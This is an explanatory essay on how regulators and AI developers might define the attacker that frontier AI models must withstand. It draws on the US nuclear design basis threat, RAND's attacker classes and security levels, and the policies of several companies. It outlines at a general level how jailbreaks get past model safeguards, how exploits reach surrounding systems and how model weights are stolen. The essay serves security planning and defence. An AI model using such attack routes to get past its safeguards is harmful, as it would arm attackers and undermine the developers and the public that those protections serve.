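# AI-assisted attackers and the reference adversary for frontier AI models

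## What a reference adversary is, and why AI makes one hard to fix

A reference adversary is the attacker, described in a rule or policy, that the operator of a dangerous technology must be able to withstand. The operator uses the description to decide how much protection is enough, and an inspector can test the defenses against it. The most developed example is the design basis threat in nuclear security, which describes the kind of attack that a power plant's guards and barriers must be able to defeat. Governments and AI companies now want something similar for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A model that can find flaws in software or plan laboratory work can do so for criminals and hostile states too, so its developer has to know which of them to prepare for.

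Those attackers use AI to look for ways past a model's restrictions, to write code that breaks into computers, and to try to steal models. Their strength therefore grows along with the technology the rule is supposed to keep safe.

### Why rules for deliberate harm need a named attacker

Most safety rules don't need to assume an attacker. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps and needs only one. If each pump fails one in every thousand times it is needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail together about one time in a million. An engineer can check the one-in-a-thousand figure against the maintenance records of similar pumps, correct the one-in-a-million figure for shared causes such as a flood in the pump room, and compare the result with a limit in the regulations.

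The multiplication in this calculation is no longer valid when there is an intruder. Someone who knows that the plant needs one of the two pumps will disable both, so the second pump adds a few minutes to the attack instead of making failure a thousand times less likely. There is also no reliable attack rate to use in place of the failure rate, because serious attacks on nuclear plants are too rare. Past attacks are a poor guide to future ones too, since people who see one approach fail will try another. Probability still matters when the regulator chooses the attacker, because it has to judge which attackers are plausible. Once it has chosen, the question for the plant is whether its defences hold against that attacker.

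A reference adversary also has to exclude some attacks, because otherwise a duty to be secure would either have no limit or require nothing specific. When members of the public complained that the US threat did not cover every conceivable attack, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2007), which licenses American reactors, answered that "there is no theoretical limit to what attack scenarios can be conceived". Its staff look at tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for.

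### The nuclear design basis threat

The public description of the US reference adversary for nuclear facilities is short. It appears in section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Purpose and scope*. It uses nearly identical words for two crimes, radiological sabotage and the theft of material usable in weapons. Power reactors have to guard only against sabotage.

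The saboteurs in the rule may use force, stealth or deception. They can attack as one group through one entrance, as several groups through several entrances, as groups and lone individuals together, or as individuals acting separately. They are well trained, including in military skills, are "willing to kill or be killed", and know enough about the plant to find the equipment that matters. They carry explosives, incapacitating agents and automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy, and they can use vehicles on land and water. They also have help from an insider, who may only pass on information or may disable alarms and join the fighting. The rule then adds an internal threat, a bomb in a land vehicle and a bomb in a boat, and either bomb may coincide with the ground assault. The last item on the list is "a cyber attack", for which the rule specifies no skills, equipment or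 other attributes.

The regulation's public text doesn't specify the number of attackers or the size of a bomb. Those details are in separate adversary characteristics documents, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) describes as containing classified or otherwise protected information, such as specific weapons and ammunition. Only people with clearance and a need to know may read them. The documents are legally guidance, and the commission can update them after its regular threat reviews without changing the regulation, as long as the changes stay within the scope of the public text. Citizens' groups called this secret rulemaking. The nuclear industry wanted the documents written into the rule so that the details could not change without its participation. The commission rejected both objections, arguing that the public text already contains everything that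 binds a plant.

Some of the method behind the secret numbers is public. The commission's staff analysed the size of terrorist groups across hundreds of attacks over several years, including the few very large ones, and considered the result alongside known assaults on protected sites and terrorist training manuals. Even a well-documented event could be counted in different ways. Nineteen hijackers carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and commenters wanted plants to face a comparable number. The commission pointed out that the US government's terrorism report for that year recorded four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI counted one act by four teams.

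Judgement also came in at a later stage. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found the process generally logical but traced several changes between the staff's first recommendations and the final threat. The staff dropped certain weapons after the industry objected to them, partly because defending against them would cost too much. The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the staff thought attackers could plausibly use against an American plant. Their standard was what a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against, and they had no written criteria for applying it. Officials told the GAO that the staff's changes came from further analysis of intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, and that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. The design basis threat has therefore always been an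 estimate of what attackers can do, trimmed to what the defender can manage, and there will be the same pressure to trim any reference adversary for AI.

Revisions have followed events. The commission added the vehicle bomb after two incidents in 1993, the bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant. After the attacks of September 2001 it issued a series of interim security orders, and on 29 April 2003 it ordered plants to defend against a tougher threat, with more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. Plants had until 29 October 2004 to put their new defences in place, a little over three years after the attacks. According to industry figures reported by GAO, security improvements since the attacks had cost more than $1.2 billion. Congress then told the commission to consider twelve factors in a formal revision, among them suicide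 attacks, large coordinated teams and cyber threats. The resulting rule, which took effect in April 2007, added the cyber attack.

The threat that reactor licensees must defend against also has an upper limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), better known as 10 CFR 50.13, excuses them from protecting against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The concern at the time was that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida. The Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts* contains the same exemption for newer reactor designs.

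In its 2007 rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained that the design basis threat describes capabilities, whoever has them, and that an attack can exceed the threat without coming from an enemy of the state. Plants are therefore not responsible for stopping every terrorist attack. The main example is an air attack. Stopping a hijacked airliner takes military weapons that a private guard force is not allowed to own, so the commission left aircraft out of the threat and relied on airport security and the armed forces. It still required plants to prepare for the large fires and explosions that a crash would cause. It also declined to draw a clear line between the duties of plants and those of government, calling such a line neither possible nor desirable.

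A description like this is of little use unless defences are tested against it. Since 1991 the commission has run mock attacks, called force-on-force inspections, in which a trained team tries to reach a set of equipment whose loss would release radiation and simulate its destruction. The attackers must keep to the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, the redesigned programme holds an inspection at each site every three years, compared with about every eight years before September 2001, and uses a professional adversary team instead of guards borrowed from the plants.

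By 1998, 27 of the 57 plants tested had failed to stop the mock attackers, even though owners had strengthened their defences beforehand, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026), a critical history from the Union of Concerned Scientists. Lyman puts today's failure rate at about five to ten per cent a year.

The commission is now loosening these tests. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted in April 2026 to stop leading the exercises by 2028. Plants will run them while the commission observes, and the results will no longer be labelled "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, a senior official at the commission, argued that the scenarios should become more realistic because plants know their own sites best, and said the commission will still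 choose the target. Lyman calls the change legally dubious, because a 2005 law requires the commission itself to conduct evaluations that include such exercises. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff had already announced plans for an industry-developed scoring system to cap how many features of the threat one exercise may combine. They conceded that this could create a perception that exercises do not test the full threat.

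The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would go further and remove the minimum of ten armed responders per site. It would also replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance", two terms the commission has treated as equivalent since 2016. The attacker described in 10 CFR 73.1 stays the same through all these changes. A regulator can therefore substantially change what a plant has to prove without changing the description of the attacker.

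### Three ways to get at a frontier model

An attacker targeting a nuclear plant has to get past its fence. In a frontier model, the capability is worth protecting, and an attacker can reach it by three routes.

One way for an attacker to get harmful help from a public model is to jailbreak it. Developers add safeguards to stop users from getting such help, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or checking who holds an account. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help the safeguards are meant to block. The attacker may be one person with an ordinary subscription, and the attempt can look much like normal use.

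Attackers can also target the software around the model, meaning the servers, accounts and connected tools through which people and programs use it. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw in such software to gain access or control. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. An attacker who takes over an employee's account might reach an internal version of the model with fewer safeguards, or use a connected tool in ways its owner did not intend.

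The most lasting damage comes from theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions for as long as they have the computers to do it, and the developer cannot take the copy back. By contrast, the developer can often close a jailbreak once someone notices it. Theft of weights usually starts with an exploit or an insider, so the second and third routes overlap, but the goals and defences differ.

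Attackers can also get capable AI without attacking the regulated developer. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so its safeguards can be removed. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, lets a rival developer reproduce part of a model's skill from ordinary conversations with it. Both affect what AI an attacker can use in the three routes.

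### The problem, stated exactly

An attacker's strength depends on its people, its money, the time it can spend, the access it starts with, and the best AI it can use. The first four would be familiar to any nuclear regulator. Write the fifth as A(t), the ability of the best AI open to the attacker at time t, and write F(t) for the ability of the best regulated model. If attackers get comparable AI after a delay L, then roughly

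A(t) = F(t − L).

This delay, the lag L, is the time between a developer's model reaching a capability and attackers being able to use a comparable one. Whenever F rises, the attacker becomes stronger L months later, even if their people, money, time and access stay constant. If an attacker can use the regulated model itself, through a jailbreak or through requests that look harmless, the lag is close to zero. So is the capability gap, which is the difference in measured ability between an attacking model and the model it attacks.

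Approving a new reactor design does not arm the people who might attack existing reactors. The nuclear threat did change, sharply in 2001, but the cause lay outside the industry. With AI, approving one model can invalidate the assessment of another. A developer may show that its safeguards withstand attackers equipped with last year's models, but that finding may stop being true when a competitor releases a stronger model, even if the first developer's product hasn't changed.

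How much this matters depends on uplift, the increase in what a person or group can do because they have AI help. If an attack depends on a scarce material, a trusted insider or years of practical skill, better AI may add little, and a description written today could stay accurate for a long time. Defenders also use AI, to find their own flaws and watch for intruders. The formula therefore doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders win. It does show that any description that omits AI rests on an unstated assumption about A(t), which becomes outdated over time.

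A reference adversary can become outdated in one of two ways, depending on how the rule describes the attacker. If the rule names resources, such as ten skilled people with a million dollars and six months, the damage those people can do grows while the wording stays the same. If it names an ability, such as finding and using a zero-day in well-defended software, the required level of protection doesn't change, but the number of people with that ability may grow from a few intelligence services to a great many criminals. A developer could comply fully with this second kind of rule and still face far more attackers who meet the threshold than anyone expected when the regulator set it.

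The nuclear exemption for enemies of the state shows why this second kind of ageing is awkward. The exemption, 10 CFR 50.13, was written with attacks in mind that normally only a foreign military could carry out, and a government could promise to deal with the few countries concerned. If AI gave small groups some of the abilities of a state, a rule that divided responsibility by the attacker's identity would leave the developer to defend against abilities that the government was meant to handle. It is also not obvious how the government would do its part. An air force can intercept a plane on its way to a reactor, but a thief who copies weights over a network works inside the developer's computers, where usually only the developer can notice the theft.

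### Fixed, revised and moving definitions

A rule-maker can define the reference adversary in three ways. The simplest is a fixed level, where the rule describes an attacker once, in terms that should keep their meaning, and developers build to that description. The best-known scale of this kind for AI is the five classes of attack operation proposed by the research organisation RAND. A fixed level lets a developer plan a secure data centre years ahead, and different inspectors can apply it in the same way. Its weakness is that it goes out of date, as just described.

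A revised level starts out the same, but someone has a duty to reopen it, on a schedule or after events such as a new model or a serious theft. The design basis threat is a revised level, with a stable public text and secret details that can be adjusted. Several company policies and AI laws also provide for review. How well this works depends on how quickly the review happens and who carries it out. The nuclear commission could take three years to move from a changed threat to finished defences because the attackers of 2004 were not much stronger than those of 2001. An AI regulator could not count on attackers changing so little in that time.

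The remaining kind is a moving definition, which refers to whatever AI is available to attackers at the time. It might require safeguards to withstand a team of a given size using the strongest model that team could obtain on the day of the test. Such a rule does not need amending when models improve, but someone has to find out what attackers can obtain. A developer also cannot know in advance what it will have to build, and may pass in March but fail in September with no change to its own defences.

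These choices lead to four views. Some people favour a fixed scale of attackers, others a level that regulators revise on a schedule or after specified events, and others a definition tied to the AI that attackers can use. A fourth group holds that safety should not rest on any definition of the attacker. The groups disagree on four questions of fact: whether AI turns weak attackers into strong ones, whether safeguards against misuse keep pace with automated searches for jailbreaks, whether developers can protect model weights once AI automates the writing of exploits, and how soon attackers get AI as capable as the regulated model.

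## The case for a fixed scale of attackers

Some defences take years to build, so a developer has to start on them before it knows how strong its attackers will be. A data centre that can keep a model safe from a capable intelligence service needs isolated networks, unusual hardware and staff who have passed background checks. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that including security features at the outset is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes the only way to get them. Data centre operators are planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If a rule changed the attacker a company had to defend against halfway through construction, the company could end up with a data centre designed for the wrong one.

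Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's AI security centre, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale data centres able to withstand the most capable states would cost tens of billions of dollars. He wants the US government to develop the technology now, so that it is available when a model turns out to need it. This plan makes sense only if today's description of the attacker still applies when the data centres open.

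A fixed scale also makes test results comparable. Suppose a developer's defences stop one team of test attackers in 2026 but not another in 2027. If both teams had the same skills, time and money, the defences have probably got worse. If the rule required a stronger team in 2027, nobody can tell from the result whether the developer neglected its security. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by holding their mock attackers to the numbers and weapons in the design basis threat.

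Companies also need to mean the same thing when they promise to be secure. RAND (2024) noted that general cybersecurity frameworks had moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements, and warned that this can lead to "wildly different conceptions" of what it takes to keep a given attacker out. That may be acceptable when a company that guesses wrong bears the loss itself, but the theft of a frontier model could hurt people who had no say in how the company protected it.

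Nevo used RAND's scale to compare the 2025 safety policies of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Google DeepMind planned to apply the second of RAND's five security levels to models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. That level should stop opportunistic professionals but not criminal syndicates or insiders. Nevo found no commitment to any specific security measure or benchmark in OpenAI's policy, which covered models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Without the scale, a reader would have struggled to tell which attackers either policy was meant to stop.

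### Five classes of attack operation

The scale comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study with Nevo as lead author. It sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC). Each class has a headcount, a duration and a budget for the specific operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
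| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far fewer resources but real access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
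| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several of them. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations are OC5. A capable criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks without a particular target in mind. The names in the table are examples, and if a name conflicts with a definition, the definition takes precedence.

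RAND concedes that a single scale simplifies attackers who differ in money, skill, size, access and infrastructure. The simplification is most visible in OC3, which puts a disgruntled researcher in the same class as a ransomware gang. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, though they have little else in common.

### How the classes lead to security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts to work out what each class of attacker could do. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry and two studied insider threats. Another 14 held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and the other four had previously worked at such companies. More than half of the group therefore had inside knowledge of these companies. That knowledge was valuable, but relying on it also gave considerable influence to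 people whose employers would have to pay for the defences.

The study lists 38 routes by which an attacker could get at model weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
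- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which means working through people

RAND included a route on the list if there was evidence of a successful real attack using it, or if most experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely. It also included a few routes because several experts testified to attacks that had never become public.

RAND then scored each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20 per cent chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent. RAND assumed that the target is an average technology company with only widely available security tools, plus the relevant defence if the route consists of breaking a specific defence. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain.

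These percentages are less exact than they look. The experts gave initial estimates, commented on draft scores and then debated them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or verbal answers, so the published numbers are a rough midpoint of the experts' opinions, not a true average. RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible if the attack had already been documented.

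A measure against a given route belongs in the lowest security level whose matching class scores above 1 for that route. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3. A company therefore needs to worry about bribery from the third level upwards, where RAND first asks for an insider-threat programme. RAND went back to the experts several times rather than apply this rule mechanically, to allow for how measures interact and for the need for backups when one fails.

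The cut-off is lenient. A route with a 10 per cent chance of success scores 1, so the rule requires no defence against it at that level. If ten attackers of that class try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. RAND points out that many attempts raise the overall odds, but the score covers only one. Cheap AI could therefore make the scores misleading just by letting more amateurs try, even if it gave them no new skill.

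Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is meant to withstand the attacker class of the same number. RAND's benchmark for each level lists the minimum measures a system would need. SL1 consists of ordinary good practice such as multifactor authentication and fairly frequent software updates. At SL2, the company keeps the weights on servers and off staff laptops. SL3 allows staff to use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and requires two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and moves critical protections from software into hardware. SL5 requires eight layers and, except in production use, keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND says a system at one of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but makes the weaker statement for SL5 that someone "could plausibly" claim it does so.

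An auditor can check most of these measures directly. SL3 also calls for testing by an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code, and SL4 adds repeated attempts to steal the weights. But RAND warns that judging whether a real system meets a level is difficult and sometimes controversial, and it does not offer the benchmarks as a compliance standard.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the measures in SL3 would already stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Two companies are therefore more likely to mean the same thing by SL2 than by SL4, which makes the shared meaning least reliable for the models that most need protection.

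The planning argument has better support. In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that some of the work might take years. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presented a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models, and concluded that they could be built today with proven technology. The facilities would have fixed software, limited connections and tight restrictions on physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This is still only a design, but a published target makes such work possible.

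Other groups have also adopted the levels. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues are turning the top level into a detailed standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). The security company Irregular, whose chief executive Dan Lahav co-wrote the RAND study, published a paper with Anthropic on the kind of protected computing that the study recommends for SL4 and SL5. In *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with Nevo, RAND credits his work on model weights with setting a standard that many frontier labs now use, although RAND is describing its own influence.

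### The same attackers, a different secret

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the classes to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems more capable or more efficient. Someone who learns a new training method can use it in every model they build afterwards, provided they have the computers and engineers, while someone who steals weights gets only one working model. Know-how is also much harder to protect than a file, because people can reveal it in conversation, for example at a party.

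The team reprinted the five definitions from 2024 with the same headcounts and budgets, but redid most of the rest. It consulted 20 experts, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. It kept the nine categories but listed 44 routes, six of them new. To produce new scores, experts judged each route yes or no, and the team converted the totals to the five-point scale. The team then compared the attackers' abilities with the strength of the defences to find levels that were too weak or too strong, and used the results to define a separate set of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5.

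A company can now choose different levels for different secrets. It might protect its weights at SL4 and its research methods at ISL2, and both numbers would refer to the same family of attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would probably take to protect a given secret from a given class of attacker, but they leave the choice of level for each secret to the company.

The classes clearly carry over from one kind of secret to another. It is less clear whether they last over time, because the study examined a new asset, not how much more an attacker could do with $1 million than they could in 2024. The workshop also took place 14 months before publication, a long time for scores that depend on attackers' tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect their assessments to need revisiting as capabilities advance.

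### Keeping the classes and redoing the scores

A fixed scale could remain usable as AI advances if the classes stay the same and experts score the routes again, as in the 2026 study. RAND allowed for this in 2024 by stating that each score "estimates current feasibility" and that some scores could change substantially.

In 2024, discovering and using a single zero-day scored 1 for amateurs and 2 for lone professionals. If AI raised an amateur's chance of success to 30 per cent, the amateur's score would rise to 2. By RAND's rule, defences against zero-days would then move down from SL2 to SL1, but the definition of an amateur operation would still be one person with several days and $1,000.

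RAND also tried to predict where such changes would come, marking seven routes whose nature it thought could change very rapidly. These included all five in the category of attacks specific to AI, but none of the four that involve running unauthorised code, the category that includes zero-days. By July 2026, after models' capabilities had improved rapidly, Nevo was calling cyberattacks the most imminent risk from AI. Anyone who redoes the scores should therefore probably redo all of them, not only those for the seven routes RAND marked.

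New scores make planning harder, however. If a defence moves from SL2 to SL1, a company that met SL1 last year may no longer meet it, even though the description of its attacker hasn't changed. While attackers' tools keep improving, the company can have a stable list of measures or a stable promise about which attackers those measures will stop, but not both.

This is a bigger problem for software security than for physical security. RAND counted eight routes that were probably feasible for states but not for anyone weaker, and most such routes involve physical access or human intelligence. A better coding model does little to help a criminal gang get past armed guards. Walls, guards and staff vetting should therefore stay useful for longer than a software filter, and they are also among the slowest measures to put in place. The scores for physical and human routes should also stay accurate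 for longer, but they were less certain from the start because the experts disagreed more about them than about ordinary hacking.

### A budget that buys more each year

The main objection to RAND's scale is that it defines attackers by their resources, so it becomes outdated as AI improves. Ten people in OC3 could come to do the work of twenty and still be classed as OC3. This also weakens the argument that a fixed scale makes tests comparable. A test team with the same size and budget will have better AI in 2027 than in 2026, so a failed test could again reflect either weaker security or a more capable test team.

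RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that models process. At that price, the $1,000 budget of an amateur (OC1) attacker pays for at least 200 million tokens, or roughly 150 million words. An OC1 attacker is also supposed to have no existing infrastructure. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model benefits from training that somebody else paid for, and RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. The definitions don't make clear whether a downloaded model counts as infrastructure.

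Nevo, the scale's lead author, agrees that AI will strengthen weaker attackers, and has written of "less-resourced adversaries that will be increasingly empowered by AI models themselves". He also expects attackers to adopt new tools faster than defenders, who often need evaluations, approvals and coordination before they can change an important system. In his July 2026 interview with RAND, he suggested that within a year, widely available models might be able to compromise an entire business network with "no skill required" from the person directing them. OC1 and OC2 are both one person with a modest budget and differ mostly in skill, so the distinction between them would then hardly matter. His claim was a forecast, and an ordinary business is an easier target than a well-defended AI company, but he still concedes a lot about the lower half of the scale.

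The wording of the classes provides a partial answer. An operation belongs to OC3 if its capability exceeds that of OC2 and is at most roughly comparable to that of ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. Taken literally, this doesn't require ten people, so an amateur whose AI does the work of ten professionals is running an OC3 operation. On this reading, the classes measure ability, and AI moves attackers up the scale without changing the scale itself.

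A fixed scale works only if someone specifies which ten professionals are the standard of comparison. The class stays fixed if they have the tools of 2024, but it gets stronger every year, under the same wording, if they have whatever tools professionals use at the time. RAND's definitions don't specify which is meant, so a regulator that adopted them would have to.

Fixing a date would not work for OC5, because its members are defined relative to public knowledge, with expertise "years ahead of the (public) state of the art". An SL5 data centre planned in 2026 and opened in 2030 will have to withstand attackers who are years ahead of what is publicly known in 2030. An absolute description would be hard to write, since the most capable states keep their methods secret. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted reported that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by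 such states had never become public.

A better answer to the objection is that the scale can stay fixed while the required level changes. A magnitude 7 earthquake is the same size every year, but a city can require new buildings to survive stronger earthquakes than old ones. RAND makes the same distinction, writing that its levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". Suppose criminals with AI could do in 2028 what took an OC4 operation in 2024. A regulator could leave the definition of OC4 alone and tell developers at SL3 to move to SL4. The developers would know what SL4 required, and could have started early on the parts that take longest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies to begin planning facilities and staff vetting now if they may one day need the top two levels.

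A regulator can raise a developer's required security level only until it reaches SL5, the highest. If AI lifted most criminals to OC3, the two lowest classes would no longer describe anyone worth planning for. Someone would also have to notice that attackers had moved up the scale and decide when to raise the requirement.

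## The case for revising the adversary on a schedule or after set events

A revised level makes it somebody's job to notice when attackers have become stronger. Between reviews, the description of the attacker doesn't change.

A developer that faces fines or lawsuits needs to know in advance what standard a regulator will apply. If its defences met the standard in force in March, the regulator cannot fault it in April because a better hacking model has come out. Auditors can finish an audit before the standard changes, and after a theft a court can look up which version applied that day. A fixed scale offers the same certainty, but its description of the threat may be out of date.

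Revising the adversary also requires somebody to defend the decision. The nuclear commission had to answer the public's objections in writing when it revised its definition of the threat. If the definition instead changed continuously, a developer's task could become much harder within a week without anyone having considered whether the added burden was justified.

AI companies accept that descriptions of attackers become outdated. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) argues that threat models, which describe who might attack and how, need regular updates to cover new methods of attack, changes in the balance between attackers and defenders, and the ways criminals actually use AI. The report also says companies should revisit their assumptions about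 the tools, skills and resources an attack takes. It sets no interval for these updates, so each company has to choose its own.

### Which attackers the current documents name

Six documents show what companies and governments have chosen so far. Three are company policies:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July
- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025
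- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in version 3.0 of September 2025

The fourth is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The other two are state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out, these laws built on the companies' own frameworks, which helps explain why they let the companies decide so much of how the attacker is described.

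| Document | Attackers it names | AI tools it assumes they have | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Depends on the model's abilities: from people with basic technical training to teams backed by top-tier states, and malicious staff | None stated | Every three to six months; release of a significantly more capable model; discovery that an internal model is significantly riskier |
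| OpenAI, version 2 | Novices and experts for biological and chemical weapons; none in the cyber thresholds | None stated | A substantially more capable model; yearly review of the framework |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | None in the cyber threshold; its security recommendations refer to RAND's levels | None stated | Yearly review, or sooner if the framework seems inadequate |
| EU Code | Outsiders not working for a state, insiders, and any others the company expects | None stated, but the company must consider what its own models can do | Yearly for the framework and usually every six months for the most capable models; sooner after serious incidents or if protections weaken |
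| California | Anyone inside or outside the company who might take or alter unreleased weights | None stated | Yearly review; a new or substantially changed model |
| New York | Much as in California | None stated | Much as in California |

Anthropic gives the most detail. If a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, its developer should show that individuals and small teams cannot misuse it, and should guard it against opportunistic theft. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of this kind, the attacker becomes a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. For models that could automate AI research, the attackers also include users backed by top-tier states and the developer's own staff, including the chief executive. Anthropic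 suggests security roughly at RAND's SL4 for the last two cases.

But these are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself commits to keeping or improving its existing protections for the first kind of model, and it says it can't offer guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers". It has also stopped attaching a list of controls to future capability levels, because it found that approach "overly rigid". Instead it specifies what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover, so that the measures can change while the promise about attackers stays the same.

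OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify the target and the amount of human help, but not the attacker. A model is Critical, the higher of two levels, if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems from a general instruction. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, asked the company to discuss which attackers it did and did not plan to withstand. The Frontier Model Forum found that most cyber thresholds across the industry are about help for people with little skill. It also found that the frameworks generally don't discuss what highly skilled, well-funded groups might do with the same tools, although such groups may be able to do the most harm.

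All six documents cover AI that helps attackers, but they treat it as a danger from the developer's own model. None specifies what AI an attacker will use against that model. A company can therefore study carefully whether its model would help a novice make a weapon without considering whether the novice could use a rival's model to get past the company's filters. The EU Code comes closest, because signatories must consider their own models' current and expected abilities when they choose which attackers to defend against, but the likely reason for this requirement is that more capable models attract more skilled thieves.

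Practice is somewhat ahead of the documents. In October 2026, Anthropic finished building an automated system that searches for jailbreaks in its own safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company hoped such a system would help it stay ahead of state-sponsored teams.

### The tools of 2023 or the tools of today

To measure uplift, a company has to decide what an attacker could do without its model. Anthropic and OpenAI both tie this baseline to a fixed date. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons depends on whether a model lets a team do what would "otherwise" take one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and a footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021. Amazon's cyber threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum reports it, counts only uplift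 "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so its baseline rises whenever public tools improve.

The choice of baseline makes a large difference over several generations of models. Suppose each new release makes hackers 10 per cent more productive than the best public tool before it. No single release would add much by Amazon's measure, but after ten releases hackers would get about 2.6 times as much done as at the start (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). Measuring against a baseline fixed at the start would show the whole increase.

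A fixed baseline also has a drawback. A model may far exceed it even when criminals can already download something just as good, in which case withholding the new model would protect nobody. The moving baseline avoids this problem by measuring what a single release contributes. But a reviewer deciding whether to toughen the reference adversary needs the fixed baseline, which measures how far the world has changed, because attackers benefit from all the models they can get, whoever made them.

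### What should set off a review

A calendar date is the easiest trigger to enforce, because a company cannot avoid the review by arguing that nothing important has happened. But the date is unrelated to changes in the threat. If attackers' abilities jump at a random moment, the next annual review comes six months later on average, and almost a year later at worst. Shorter intervals reduce the wait but can make the reviews worse. Anthropic originally tested its models every three months, but in 2024, after completing one round three days late, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

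The developer's own new model is a more natural trigger, since a more capable model is both more useful to criminals and more worth stealing, and the developer knows about it before anyone else. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Less than four weeks later, on 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had placed a model at that level, and said that Astra needed stronger safeguards.

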